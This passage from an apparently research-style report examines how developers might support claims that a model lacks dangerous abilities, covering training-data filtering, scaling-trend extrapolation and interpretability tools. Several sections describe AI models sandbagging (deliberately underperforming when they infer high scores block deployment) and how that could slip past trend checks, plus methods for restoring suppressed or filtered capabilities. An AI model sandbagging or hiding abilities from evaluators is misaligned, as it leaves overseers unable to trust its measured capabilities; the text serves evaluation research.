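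This is a good result, but only against attacks with a small budget. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which someone could rent for a few hundred dollars at most, and the fine-tuning text was less than 0.1% of the size of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run this attack could afford to run it for longer. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

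An attacker who has the right document may not need to fine-tune at all. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The claim of inability therefore holds after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but not when the prompt includes a paragraph with the relevant information. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and abstracts together.

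O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the relevant passage could just read it. This is fair for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing for a difficult paper that a novice could find but not understand, because a model that explained the paper would help.

Filtering the training data gives a developer evidence, before any testing, that a model lacks a capability. If a fact was never in the data, the model probably doesn't know it, which makes the model less likely to have a capability that depends on that fact. This evidence is only as strong as the filter, and one filter let through any document that contained only one of the listed terms, without further checks.

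### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had tried to limit. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model by giving an earlier one, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed hacking ability rose steadily with this additional training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

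Moonshot then measured the effect with an internal test. An agent received the source code and compiled program of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
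|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material from training doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still improved on K3 by 83% as much as it would have with the material. K3 had presumably already learned a good deal about security before the removal, so filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might limit a model more. On the other hand, K3.1 Pro is known to score 90.5% when trained with the material, so someone with similar data and enough computing power could probably restore most of the difference.

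*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim concerns how the new Kimi model ranks against other models, and Moonshot doesn't claim that the model is unable to hack. OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it claims that gpt-oss adds little to the risk from existing open-weight models.

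Kimi K3 shows how much later training can change an open-weight model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Three months later, Moonshot had trained the same model from 33.3% to 90.5% on the company's own test. Few attackers could afford that much training, but K3's July scores greatly understated what its weights could do after it.

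Better general training could similarly raise gpt-oss's hacking score, even if it contained no security material. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures at hacking had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, which may be why further training on hacking achieved so little.

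### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

If a safe's random eight-digit code appears nowhere in a model's training data, the model has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it in one try, however intelligent it is. Some facts about dangerous pathogens are a little like that code. They come from particular experiments, and only a small share of documents report them, using distinctive words that a filter can find. The limits on how much information a model's weights can store provide a related argument.

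Filtering does not limit hacking ability in a comparable way. A model can learn most of what it needs to exploit a flaw from ordinary programming: how to read unfamiliar code, predict what a program will do with an unusual input, and try again after an error. A developer who removed everything that contributes to hacking would no longer have a useful programming model.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for behaviour such as toxicity that requires no precise knowledge. Models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text removed were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. Hacking seems to fall between precise facts and toxicity, because it depends partly on facts about particular systems and largely on general skill.

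Even for facts, the guarantee from filtering weakens as models improve. Few scientific facts are completely arbitrary, so a strong model may work out a missing one from related knowledge or find it through an experiment. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weren't trained as assistants or agents, so they are weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could reconstruct. Facts are also much easier to put back than skills, since a user can paste them into a prompt. Filtering therefore seems most useful for information that an attacker would struggle to find elsewhere and that a model couldn't work out.

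## Extrapolating from other model sizes

Like filtered training data, other models' results can give a developer some reason to expect, before any test, that a model lacks an ability. Performance often improves in a regular way as developers increase a model's size, the amount of training text and the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). People extend these trends to estimate the performance of models they haven't fully tested.

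Researchers extrapolate from other model sizes for three purposes. They predict from small models when larger ones will gain an ability, which could support the claim that a model is too small to do a task. They estimate the most that models with a given amount of training compute achieve, which could support the claim that models with that much compute don't do the task. They also look for scores so far below the trend that the model may be sandbagging. If a low score is close to the trend, that could support the claim that it is what we would expect from a model of this kind.

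### Predicting when an ability appears

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Its pretraining loss is the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct token, given here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so a lower loss is better. Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up, but performance on a particular task may stay at chance for a long time and then start to rise, which researchers call emergence. This complicates inability claims because a model just short of the emergence point gets the same score as one far from it.

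Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to predict that point while every available model is still at chance. They describe performance on a task as

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which emergence begins, B is the score at chance and A is how fast the score rises afterwards. Suppose a test with four options has B = 25%, E = 2.0 nats and A = 100 percentage points per nat. Models with losses of 2.5 and 2.05 both score 25%, and a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 35%.

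Scores at chance don't reveal E. But Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task moves E towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. With D as the number of examples and k, α and c as constants to estimate, they write

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

They fine-tune many intermediate versions of a small model on different amounts of data and fit the two equations jointly. To estimate when models will start to succeed without fine-tuning, they then set D to the small number of examples a prompt would contain.

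They fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model OpenLLaMA and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted emergence point was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tasks. They also measured how far ahead the method can predict emergence by leaving out the best of the small versions. It worked from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and 3.9 times less on GSM8K (school mathematics), but only 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions.

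A developer might use such a law to argue that its next model, with twice the compute of the last, will still perform at chance, but this argument applies only to people who prompt the model with a few examples. The same curves show that fine-tuned models start to succeed earlier, so an attacker who can train the weights may get a useful result from a model that performs at chance when prompted. To cover that attacker, the developer should set D to the number of examples the attacker could collect.

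The emergence point also depends on the training text. A second OpenLLaMA series, which differed only in its training text, began to succeed earlier on both tasks that Snell and colleagues compared. They also applied their method to difficult programming problems, of which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction, and it assumes that Meta would keep using the same data, which was reportedly not chosen with programming in mind. A 100-billion-parameter model from another developer might therefore still be able to program.

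Some apparent emergence comes from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a ten-step answer counts only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right half the time scores 0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%, while one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 35%. Evaluators who score the steps separately can see the improvement before the full-answer score rises. Snell and colleagues reply that MMLU and the common-sense questions showed emergence even when they measured the probability of the right answer. All-or-nothing scoring may also reflect what an attacker needs, since an exploit with one wrong step in ten probably won't run.

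### How often the trends hold

Forecasts can reach much further once models have begun to succeed. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models with up to 1,000 times less compute. Many other tasks are less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

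Only some of these irregularities could make a ceiling too low. If performance on a task gets steadily worse with scale, a forecast of no improvement is wrong but safe. The dangerous cases are sudden jumps and tasks on which performance falls at first and then recovers. So the 39% figure doesn't mean that a ceiling based on a trend would fail 61% of the time, but a developer still has to show that the trend for a dangerous task is regular rather than assume it.

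Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were designed. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. On one set of common-sense questions, performance changed direction with scale in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. One study found no trend on a reading test because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A flat line across a few models may therefore mean only that the models were too similar.

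The best recent evidence for predictability comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute, without going through loss:

−log Q = a / F^α

Here F is training compute, and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. If α were 0.3, ten times the compute would halve −log Q. If a model scored 25%, one with ten times the compute would then score 50%, and one with a hundred times the compute would score 71%. On twelve tests, the fitted curves predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about two percentage points. The error on school mathematics was 5.6 points.

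But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curves only to models at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. That is reasonable for planning a training run, but it excludes tasks that every model so far has failed, which are the ones where people would most like to claim that a model is incapable. They also used one training recipe and didn't study fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. When they trained on general web text alone, accuracy on programming and mathematics fell to chance, so even a good curve holds only for a particular mixture of data.

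Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but extrapolating it far can still be unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found regular trends in loss down to models with 4 million parameters, provided that researchers try hundreds of training settings at each size. The paper builds on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities when trained on the same data, even if nobody knows in advance what those abilities will be. This relationship breaks down if the data changes. The trends extended well to models about ten times larger, but beyond that, small sampling errors grew until separate estimates of the same curve disagreed widely.

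Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that average loss added nothing to a forecast that already used a model's past accuracy. They trained a small neural network on the histories of other models' training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the remaining 80% on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, had an error of 3.56 points even though they gave it the true future losses. The losses on individual tokens helped a little, so averaging them seems to discard useful information.

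This predictor also gives a range, which is more useful for setting a ceiling than a single forecast. Its 80% range contained 77.6% of the actual scores. If the misses were evenly split, about 11% of scores were above the range, close to the intended 10%. That is good calibration, but a safety case that accepted an 11% chance of the model exceeding its ceiling on each dangerous task would not be very reassuring. In all the tasks, the model picked from set answers, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks where it writes its own answer may scale differently.

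### The most that models with a given compute budget reach

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high scores go among models with the same pretraining compute. They used existing results for about 5,000 models and tested about 2,400 more. Most were open-weight models that had been trained further after pretraining. For each of six tests, they fitted a capability boundary, a curve that 98% of models at a given level of compute should score below. The fit weights a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best scores. They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because every family of models has outliers.

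The curve rises with the logarithm of compute and levels off. The table gives its height at 10^24 operations, roughly the number needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens. The fit behind these figures does not separate the models by date.

| Test | What it covers | 98% boundary | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
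| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 53.9% | No, it rose |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps about a story | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42.4% | Yes |

To check stability, Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. On four of the six tests, that share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

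An error of two percentage points can double the number of models that score above the boundary. With a 98% boundary, 2% of models should score above it, or 20 in every 1,000. If only 96% of new models fall below it, 40 in every 1,000 are above it. This matters because exceptions refute claims that a model can't do something.

Each of these checks looked only three months ahead and covered only the range of compute that both periods shared. They show that a boundary can stay the same for a few months, but not that it can be extended to larger models. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves provide a longer check, with release dates up to March 2026. The best of them mostly stayed under the earlier boundaries, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

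In a separate analysis, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. These figures probably exaggerate the change at fixed compute, because they hold only the number of parameters fixed, and a newer model of the same size may have trained on much more text. Still, anyone who concluded from the early models that 13 billion parameters were too few for competition mathematics would have been badly wrong within four years.

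### From a boundary to an inability claim

Suppose the boundary at a model's level of compute is 40% and a task becomes dangerous at 60%. The developer wants to conclude that the model can't reach 60%.

About 2% of models lie above a 98th-percentile boundary, and an attacker can train many versions of a model and keep the best. If each of 100 versions had an independent 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%. The real figure is probably lower, because versions of the same model are far from independent. But an upper bound over all permitted methods has to cover the outliers that Zhang and colleagues had good statistical reasons to leave out. Adding a margin helps only if we know how far above the curve the outliers go, and we can't learn that from the 98th percentile.

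The boundary also depends on how many developers have tried to improve their models at the task. Thousands have tried to raise their scores on tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far fewer have trained models to exploit software flaws or plan a biological attack. A boundary for either of those two tasks could be low because almost nobody has tried, and the first serious attempt might exceed it.

Pretraining compute also doesn't account for anything done to a model after pretraining. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would sit at the same point on Zhang and colleagues' horizontal axis, although the later training more than doubled the score on Moonshot's hacking test.

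Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as an estimate for the models they observed, and say that a new kind of training recipe could raise it. They propose refitting the curve when too many new models exceed it. This works well for somebody planning a training budget, who can adjust the plan. An inability claim based on the boundary, however, would be corrected only after somebody had built a model that the claim ruled out.

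Comparing a model with a single stronger one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and o3, avoids the problem with percentiles but still depends on known methods.

The argument is probably stronger for knowledge than for skills. Base models scored close to the boundary on tests of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Later training seems to add a lot of skill and little knowledge, which fits the evidence from filtered models. A boundary should therefore be more trustworthy for recalling obscure facts than for hacking, as long as the claim excludes prompts and tools that supply the facts. Boundaries could also help a regulator decide which of several thousand open-weight models to test first, since a few exceptions matter less when the boundaries only set the order of testing.

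### Gains without a larger model

How much a new method could lift a model above its boundary depends on how much such methods have added in the past. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Different tests use different scales, so they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model with training compute F reaches some score with the new technique, and an unmodified model would need compute F′ to reach the same score, then

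compute-equivalent gain = F′ / F

Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one.

| Technique | Gain on the tests in question | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | The same |
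| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | The same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and 0.1% of that is $50,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, which is why Davidson and colleagues think these improvements are hard to govern.

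They did no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains apply to a narrow range of tasks, so a browser that helps as much as 13 times the compute on factual questions might not help at all with chess. The techniques date from 2023 or earlier, and developers now use most of them routinely. A recent capability boundary therefore already includes much of their effect, and adding it again would count it twice. A ceiling needs to allow for the next technique with a similarly large effect.

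OpenAI used one such technique the following year, when it trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute the earlier GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On advanced science questions and two mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. If the boundary on a test were 40% at 10^23 operations and 55% at 10^24, a gain of that size would lift the boundary at 10^23 to about 55%.

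The compute needed for a given level of ability also falls over time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho points out that gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did, though both used the same amount of training compute. Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At a tenfold rate, it falls by a factor of four in about seven months. A factor of four is roughly the furthest ahead that Snell and colleagues could predict emergence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate.

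All these rates are uncertain. Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. He notes that none fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses. He suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data, which is also the change that breaks the link between loss and ability.

A tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level and boundaries that barely move on four tests out of six can both be true, because the two kinds of study cover different models. MIRI's estimate is based on the models that have reached a given level with the least compute so far, while Zhang and colleagues use the 98th percentile of a large collection and ignore the most extreme results. The best few models, which matter most for an inability claim, could improve quickly while 98% of the collection stays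 under the old curve.

Scaffolds can still raise scores, though the evidence is uneven. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 in accuracy with a scaffold it wrote itself, and more with scaffolds from stronger models. The best scaffolds exploited regularities in the tests and solved parts of the problems with ordinary code, so some of the gain might not carry over to messier tasks. But an attacker could also ask a stronger model for a scaffold, and wouldn't care whether the weaker model or the code did the work.

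*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) finds that elaborate scaffolds add little to strong agents on machine-learning tasks and often make them worse. It suggests that developers now train these agents to do the planning and self-correction that scaffolds used to provide, within a simple loop. But in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models that could carry out each step of a scaffolded search failed to learn the whole search on their own in two puzzle-like settings, whatever training data the experimenters tried. An upper bound based on models without scaffolds would miss what such models can do with scaffolds.

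Davidson and colleagues also recommend a safety margin below the dangerous level. The size of past gains suggests that a sensible minimum would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. But the researchers don't know how far several gains can accumulate in one model, so even that margin may be too small.

### Scores that fall below the trend

Trends can also help to judge whether a model is failing on purpose. In the Redwood Research analysis, Clymer suggests that a model that starts to sandbag may score noticeably below the trend set by earlier models. To avoid this, it would have to work out what score people expected and aim for it, which he thinks would be difficult, especially for the first models that try. METR made a related comparison when it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be "on trend".

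A low score is stronger evidence of sandbagging when the trend is regular, as Clymer also points out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would score far below the trend 80% of the time. An honest model might score that low 5% of the time on a task with a regular trend, but half the time on a task with an erratic one.

| | Regular trend | Erratic trend |
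|---|---|---|
| Probability of sandbagging after a score far below trend | 64% | 15% |
| Probability of sandbagging after a normal score | 2.3% | 4.3% |

A low score on the regular task is a serious warning and a normal one is fairly reassuring, but on the erratic task neither changes the original 10% much. If dangerous tasks resemble the ones that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined, many of them will be erratic.

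Evaluators can look for the same kind of anomaly within one model's results. Models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model that fails easy questions and passes harder ones looks suspicious. Clymer thinks that if a model sandbags only on a few important tasks, such as safety research, the contrast with its other work may expose it. It could instead underperform at research in general, but then it would have to withstand a large number of engineers trying to make it better at research. Sandbagging is easier when evaluators don't know what performance to expect. Clymer's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector, for which there is no established level of performance.

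Honest models can have uneven profiles too. In a September 2026 comparison listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index of mathematical ability and 164 on a similar index for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was behind it overall but ahead in software. These differences may only reflect what each company chose to train for.

The trend can also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its general index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came around the time reasoning models appeared. A year later, a model capable of a 15-point gain could have held back 7 points and still matched the old trend.

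A score on the trend therefore shows at most that the testers got about as much out of this model as out of earlier ones, not that the model can do no better. If they used the same poor method on all of them, the whole trend is too low and no model stands out. Under the old CyberSecEval prompt, for example, a series of models could have scored close to zero on buffer overflows, and GPT-4 Turbo's result would have looked normal.

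## Looking inside the model for missing abilities

Repeated testing, training and trends all rely on a model's scores, and a low score can always mean that the testers missed something. Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, might avoid this problem. If researchers could read the mechanisms in a model's weights, they could check whether the one required for a dangerous task is missing, however the model performs in tests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models will make it possible to "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have".

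People argue this way about ordinary machines. An engineer who opens a radio and finds no transmitter can say that it won't broadcast, without trying every combination of switches. For a language model, the argument needs three premises:

1. A model needs a recognisable mechanism to do the task.
2. The search method would find that mechanism if the model had it.
3. The search covers the whole model.

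All three are easy to defend for the radio because its designer drew a circuit diagram, but nobody has such a diagram for a language model.

### Linear probes and hidden knowledge

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one fact from that list. To build a probe for whether an answer is correct, researchers collect answers they have already marked, run the model on each, and record the activations h at one layer. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

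p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for wrong ones, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) used such a probe to test whether models know facts that they don't state. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, who made a product and which label released a record. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the right answer if it had never come up. They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

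The score can come from the model's output, as the probability that it generates the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is right. It can also come from the probe. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of replying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

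The probe found more knowledge than any output score did for all three models and all four kinds of fact, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A tester who applied the rule of three to those attempts would correctly conclude that the model gives the right answer less than 0.3% of the time, but could be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't know it.

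Someone with access to the weights could exploit this. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the list raised it to 32.0%. So the models often contained the information needed to identify a correct answer that they almost never generated. This helps an attacker who can list the candidate answers, such as bus manufacturers, but nobody can list every possible laboratory procedure.

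These results raise the lower bound on what the models know. Finding nothing with the probe would not have set an upper bound, because the facts might have been readable at another layer or with a more complicated classifier. Gekhman and colleagues similarly explain that one successful internal score is enough to prove hidden knowledge, and that they did not look for the best one. A probe also needs labeled examples, so evaluators can only use it to look for things they have thought of.

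### Recovering hidden abilities from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internals and see whether its score rises. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to the weights. They increased the noise in small steps, repeated this with five sets of random numbers, and looked for a peak in the score. Noise should rarely improve a model that is doing its best, but it may disrupt whatever makes a model underperform.

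When a prompt told the models to do badly, adding noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test that were compared statistically. The most interesting case was Mistral Large, which was not told to fail but was shown a developer's note saying that the company would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a model with that success rate would solve all 30 about five times in a million.

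Noise did much worse in a later comparison, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 0% to 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores. The paper's own method, reference-grafting, recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning.

To graft, they record a model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, and t is the average position along v when the model is performing well. They then run the model without the password and replace each activation h with

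h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

The second term removes the activation's current position along v, and the third adds the position it would have in the unlocked model. The rest of the activation stays the same. A search selects the five layers to edit by how closely the edited model's answers match the unlocked model's.

The position matters because the model unlocks only once its activations pass a threshold. In one small Qwen model, activations were at about −28 when it was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the graft had moved them about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Hofstätter and colleagues had reported that steering failed on locked models. Le and colleagues think it failed because it only pushed the activations in the right direction, without making sure they passed the threshold. An evaluator who steered this model with increasing strength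 but stopped at +20 would have seen no change and mistaken the low accuracy for the limit of the model's ability.

| What Le and colleagues grafted | Share of the hidden gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple-choice questions | 94–101% |
| Three locked programming models, writing code | 92–105% |
| One locked general model, writing code | 39% |
| Three models that reinforcement learning had taught to fail when they noticed a test | 95–101% |
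| Locked models, with a direction taken from prompted sandbagging | About 0% |
| Circuit-broken models | −11% |

Circuit-breaking is training that disrupts a model's internal activity, in this case whenever the password is missing. The models still did well with the password, so they had kept the ability, but no fixed edit that Le and colleagues tried could restore their performance without it. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when only the answer letter was scored. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the actual recovery was about 35%.

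In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They recorded every head's output on 400 exam questions, once with the model prompted to answer correctly and once with it prompted to fail. They linked the heads whose outputs varied together most strongly and sorted them into groups. In four models, and with four ways of forming the groups, heads had fewer links within their group when the model was prompted to fail. The change was small. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head's links within its group fell from 7.0% to 5.9% of all possible links.

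Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more of the suppressed score than switching off random heads, and lowered the score by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. The gains were often modest. When the researchers also wrote the start of Mistral-24B's answers, switching off the heads raised its score from 30.8% to 36.8%. Training small adjustments to those heads raised it to 71.4%, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning did. On two password-locked models, however, switching off heads added less than 1.5 points to what prompting alone achieved. Even the trained adjustments did no better overall than putting five worked examples in the prompt. Niyigaba and colleagues never needed the password, which is an advantage for evaluators.

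### Locked abilities and unknown ones

The method recovered the hidden ability in all eleven models, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%. That bound assumes the eleven models are independent samples of the ones that matter, but they are far from independent because the same team locked all of them in the same way. When Le and colleagues changed how the model had come to underperform, recovery sometimes fell to zero.

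Grafting also needs examples of the model performing well, and getting these from a locked model requires the password. Le and colleagues partly solved this problem. A direction they had measured on school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology, so it seems to encode that the model is holding back, regardless of subject. An evaluator could therefore take examples from a harmless task, provided the model performs honestly on it at least some of the time and underperforms on both tasks for the same reason. A few unlocked examples from school science recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous questions, compared with about 28% without any use of the password.

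If grafting changes nothing, the model may have no hidden ability, or a different mechanism may be hiding one. The evaluators in the sandbagging auditing game, whose tools included probes, classified only one model in five correctly before they could train the models.

Most underestimates in the history of AI testing probably had nothing to do with models hiding abilities. GPT-4 Turbo failed at buffer overflows because its testers gave it no debugger and no room to reason. It had no honest state to copy from and no gate to open, so grafting would presumably have left its score near zero, and an evaluator might have taken this as confirmation that it lacked the skill. These methods can provide evidence against one explanation of a low score, that the model is suppressing an ability in a way researchers have already studied. The score they produce is still a lower bound, although Le and colleagues,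 following earlier work, describe such interventions as upper-bound estimates.

### Sparse autoencoders and the part they leave out

An inventory of everything the model represents would help show that something is missing. Reading the neurons one at a time doesn't provide this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to recover those directions.

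It takes an activation x and calculates a strength z for each of many thousands of candidate features, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions d:

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ

In the standard version, training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "DNA sequences". An evaluator could read through the labels and report that none concerns, say, making toxins.

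*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how complete such an inventory would be, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for 71% of the activations' variance (how much they differ from their average). Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best found 43%.

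The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found the common features and missed the rare ones because of how they are trained. A feature that is active on one input in 20 contributes 5,000 times as much to the reconstruction error as an equally strong one that is active on one input in 100,000, so training tends to devote little capacity to the rarer feature. When all the features were equally common, one SAE design found 99.9% of them. Features for a dangerous skill that ordinary text seldom requires are likely to be among the rare ones.

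Sensible labels don't prove that the inventory is right, either. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose features had to stay at or near random starting values. Some of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs.

The usual measure of completeness can also be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that their SAEs for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But a few enormous activations put about 99.9% of that variance along a single direction, which an SAE can reproduce almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

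error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

For this model the correction factor is about 890, so a total error of 0.037% means that 33% of everything outside the dominant direction is unexplained. Across the models studied, the unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the error by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

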